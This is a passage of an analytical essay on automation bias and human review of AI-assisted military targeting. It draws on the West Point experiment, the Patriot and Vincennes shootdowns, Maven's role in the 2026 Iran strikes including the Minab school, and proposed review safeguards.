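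Kahn and colleagues ran the same test in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They focused on the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the comparison group.

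Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public. Cadets had done much better during practice, but the gap remained after the analysis accounted for this. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as thoroughly tested, which suggests they adjusted their trust to the evidence.

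Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 44 to 45 per cent of these rounds. This probably exaggerates people's distrust. If 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and got AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there would be about 524 easier rounds with advice, and the analysis covers 516. It therefore seems to count cadets as rejecting the advice when they kept a correct answer that the AI had confirmed.

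The cadet results are encouraging, but the experiment made review easier than it often is in war. Cadets judged the aircraft before they saw the advice, could check the advice against a picture, and had only ten rounds to complete. The experiment also didn't test whether people overlook a problem when the software raises no alarm. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier research review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software of varying accuracy. Better targeting software could therefore make reviewers less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

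Neither experiment varied how strong the enemy was, so they can't show whether an evenly matched rival makes reviewers less careful.

### How supervision of the Patriot failed

In 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing the Tornado's two crew and the F-18's pilot. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures, made more likely by the habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings.

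The Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft also failed to answer the battery's electronic identification request. The British inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad for the threat from Iraq, and that the crew had trained to recognise general threats but not to spot false alarms. The battery lacked its own communications equipment, which limited the crew's view of other air traffic. The crew had the authority to hold fire, but they had little time and few independent reasons to doubt what the system showed them.

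In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and called for better identification equipment, a shared picture of the airspace, and more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley, a psychologist who had worked on the system for decades, urged the Army to rethink what it expected of operators and to train them until they had real expertise. People supervising a machine need to understand it well enough to recognize when it is wrong.

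The board also noted that a largely automatic system suited heavy missile attacks, but there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft over Iraq. The extra operator control the board recommended would have been much riskier against an enemy with hundreds of good missiles.

People can also fail by overruling a machine that is right. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues say the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

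### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. US Central Command reported that American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day and more than 13,000 by April 9. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* counts 13,500 American strikes and says the Maven Smart System supported almost all of them.

According to Vision of Humanity, Maven analyses radar, video and satellite images, classifies objects and gives each detection a confidence score. Once someone has formally identified a target, the software suggests weapons and ranks ways to attack. An officer then authorises the strike or passes it on for further approval, so the process includes human review, at least on paper.

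This approval could have involved real review despite the pace. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but 42 people each working a 12-hour shift could have spent half an hour on each target, and much of the work could have come earlier. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that officials had been developing potential targets for several years and had added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. That would have spread the work over more time, but it also left more files to check, some with intelligence that was years old.

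The military's goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, is a stronger reason for concern. In exercises, 20 soldiers using Maven handled a targeting workload that took about 2,000 people in 2003. If 20 people split 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, which Vision of Humanity treats as apparent confirmation that the military reached its goal. His remark is weak evidence about human review, however, because software can assemble a target file in seconds even if an officer then studies it for an hour.

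Steven Feldstein, a former US official, called the time available for review "exceedingly small" but gave no figure (quoted in O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). There seem to be no public figures for how long reviewers spent on each target or how many targets they refused. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn were still proposing questions for lawmakers to ask about AI targeting and the protection of civilians (*Questions for Congress*, 2026).

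The number of mistakes is also unknown. A human rights group counted more than 1,700 civilian deaths, according to Vision of Humanity, but this total doesn't separate civilians targeted by mistake from those killed near intended targets.

The two sides were far from equal, so parity doesn't explain the campaign's speed. Cooper said that AI helped American leaders decide faster than the enemy could react, a motive that also applies against a weaker enemy. Speed may have helped on the first day, when the strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, but its later value is less clear. O'Connor reports that by July, Cooper was telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, which suggests that the United States could have spent longer on many of the targets.

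#### The school in Minab

On the first day, missiles hit a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab, reportedly killing between about 150 and 175 people, most of them children. The US military had not officially accepted responsibility by September, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), although several news organisations cite American officials who confirmed the military's involvement.

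The building had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. Officers had created the target's coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Futurism. An analyst had noticed changes at a site in Minab years earlier, but The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, says that others missed the analyst's note and that the military's systems did not share information.

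Accounts of AI's part differ. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) repeats a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target. *Bloomberg* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, lists excessive trust in AI among the causes, along with old intelligence and late updates to satellite images. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, sources blamed people. These accounts are compatible, because software can recommend a school as a target if people have left it listed in a database as a military building.

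Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The Pentagon's inquiry could settle much of this, but it was still unpublished in late November. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that a related intelligence review was also late.

If someone did review the target, a lack of independent information probably mattered more than a lack of time. Semafor explains that reviewers with outdated files had little reason to doubt that the area was military. Another minute with the same files would not have helped. A specialist comparing old and new satellite photographs could have seen the new walls and the separate entrance, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for this. Ten minutes with a current photograph might have saved the school, which also had a website and appeared on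 Google Maps.

An earlier strike shows how software can direct attention without making the decision. During an American raid in Syria in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the vehicle was carrying three farm workers, two of whom died. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) also finds that civilian harm rose in Somalia when the military introduced AI targeting there. This is evidence against the claim that AI made strikes safer, but it doesn't prove that AI made them more dangerous, because the number and kind of strikes may also have changed.

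### Ways to help reviewers keep up

#### Setting limits beforehand

Planners can settle some questions before the fighting starts, when they have more time to think. If the Patriot's criteria had matched the missiles Iraq had, the software might not have mistaken the Tornado for one. Before the Iran war, the Pentagon had a programme that called for mapping where civilians were and analysing the risks to them ahead of an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one.

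Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties. Some of them may have been defending their own work, but a school on an old target list is the kind of mistake such planning could catch. Limits like these are attractive against an equal opponent because they hardly slow an army down in battle. But a capable enemy can learn what the software will not attack and hide there, and someone has to keep the limits current.

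#### Sampling decisions

Reviewers who check a small random sample of targets can estimate the error rate over time, but they will miss most of the errors. Suppose a system produces 1,000 targets a day, ten of them mistakes, and reviewers check 50. They will find an average of half a mistake a day, and on about 60 per cent of days they will find none. After 20 days they will have checked 1,000 targets and found about ten mistakes, enough for a rough estimate of the error rate, but about 190 other mistakes will have gone through.

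AI companies already use sampling, as Anthropic does with the agent activity its software flags, but there is little public evidence on how well it works in combat. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* goes further and calls for a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm. A pause would have been far easier for the United States against Iran than against an equal opponent that was still firing. Sampling without a pause barely slows the fighting, but it needs analysts and surveillance aircraft that a close rival would keep busy.

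#### Slowing certain kinds of attack

An army could limit longer checks to fixed buildings with old files. If 100 of the first day's 1,000 targets in Iran had each needed another half-hour, five people could have done the extra 50 hours of work in ten hours. The other 900 strikes could have gone ahead as planned.

A slow review step would be only a small disadvantage even against an equal opponent, as long as it excluded targets that move or shoot. Keeping the fast category small would be difficult, because commanders under pressure have a reason to call more targets urgent. Everyone involved also has to understand the slow step, and not everyone did when the Patriot shot down the F-18.

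#### Letting machines check machines

After Minab, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. A program that compares each target file with the latest satellite image could have detected the wall in Minab, and fatigue wouldn't affect its performance.

How much a second program helps depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. If each program misses 10 per cent of bad targets and their mistakes are unrelated, one bad target in 100 gets past both. If both rely on the same outdated database, as many as ten in 100 do. A checker can also have a bug of its own, as CrowdStrike's did. No one has published a test of Central Command's new checks.

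Machine checking adds almost no delay, so armies will probably prefer it to other remedies against an equal opponent. It could also shorten the queue: if software cleared two of every three targets in the earlier example, a single reviewer could just keep up with the rest, but no person would look at the cleared targets. An equal opponent would also have the skill to look for deceptions that fool both programs.

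A simpler change would be to copy the West Point experiment and make reviewers judge a target before they see the software's recommendation. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 research review that found the best designs against automation bias get people to verify the machine's output themselves. If judging first added a minute per target, an army bombing warehouses could easily spare the time, but a Patriot crew with a missile three minutes away might not be able to.
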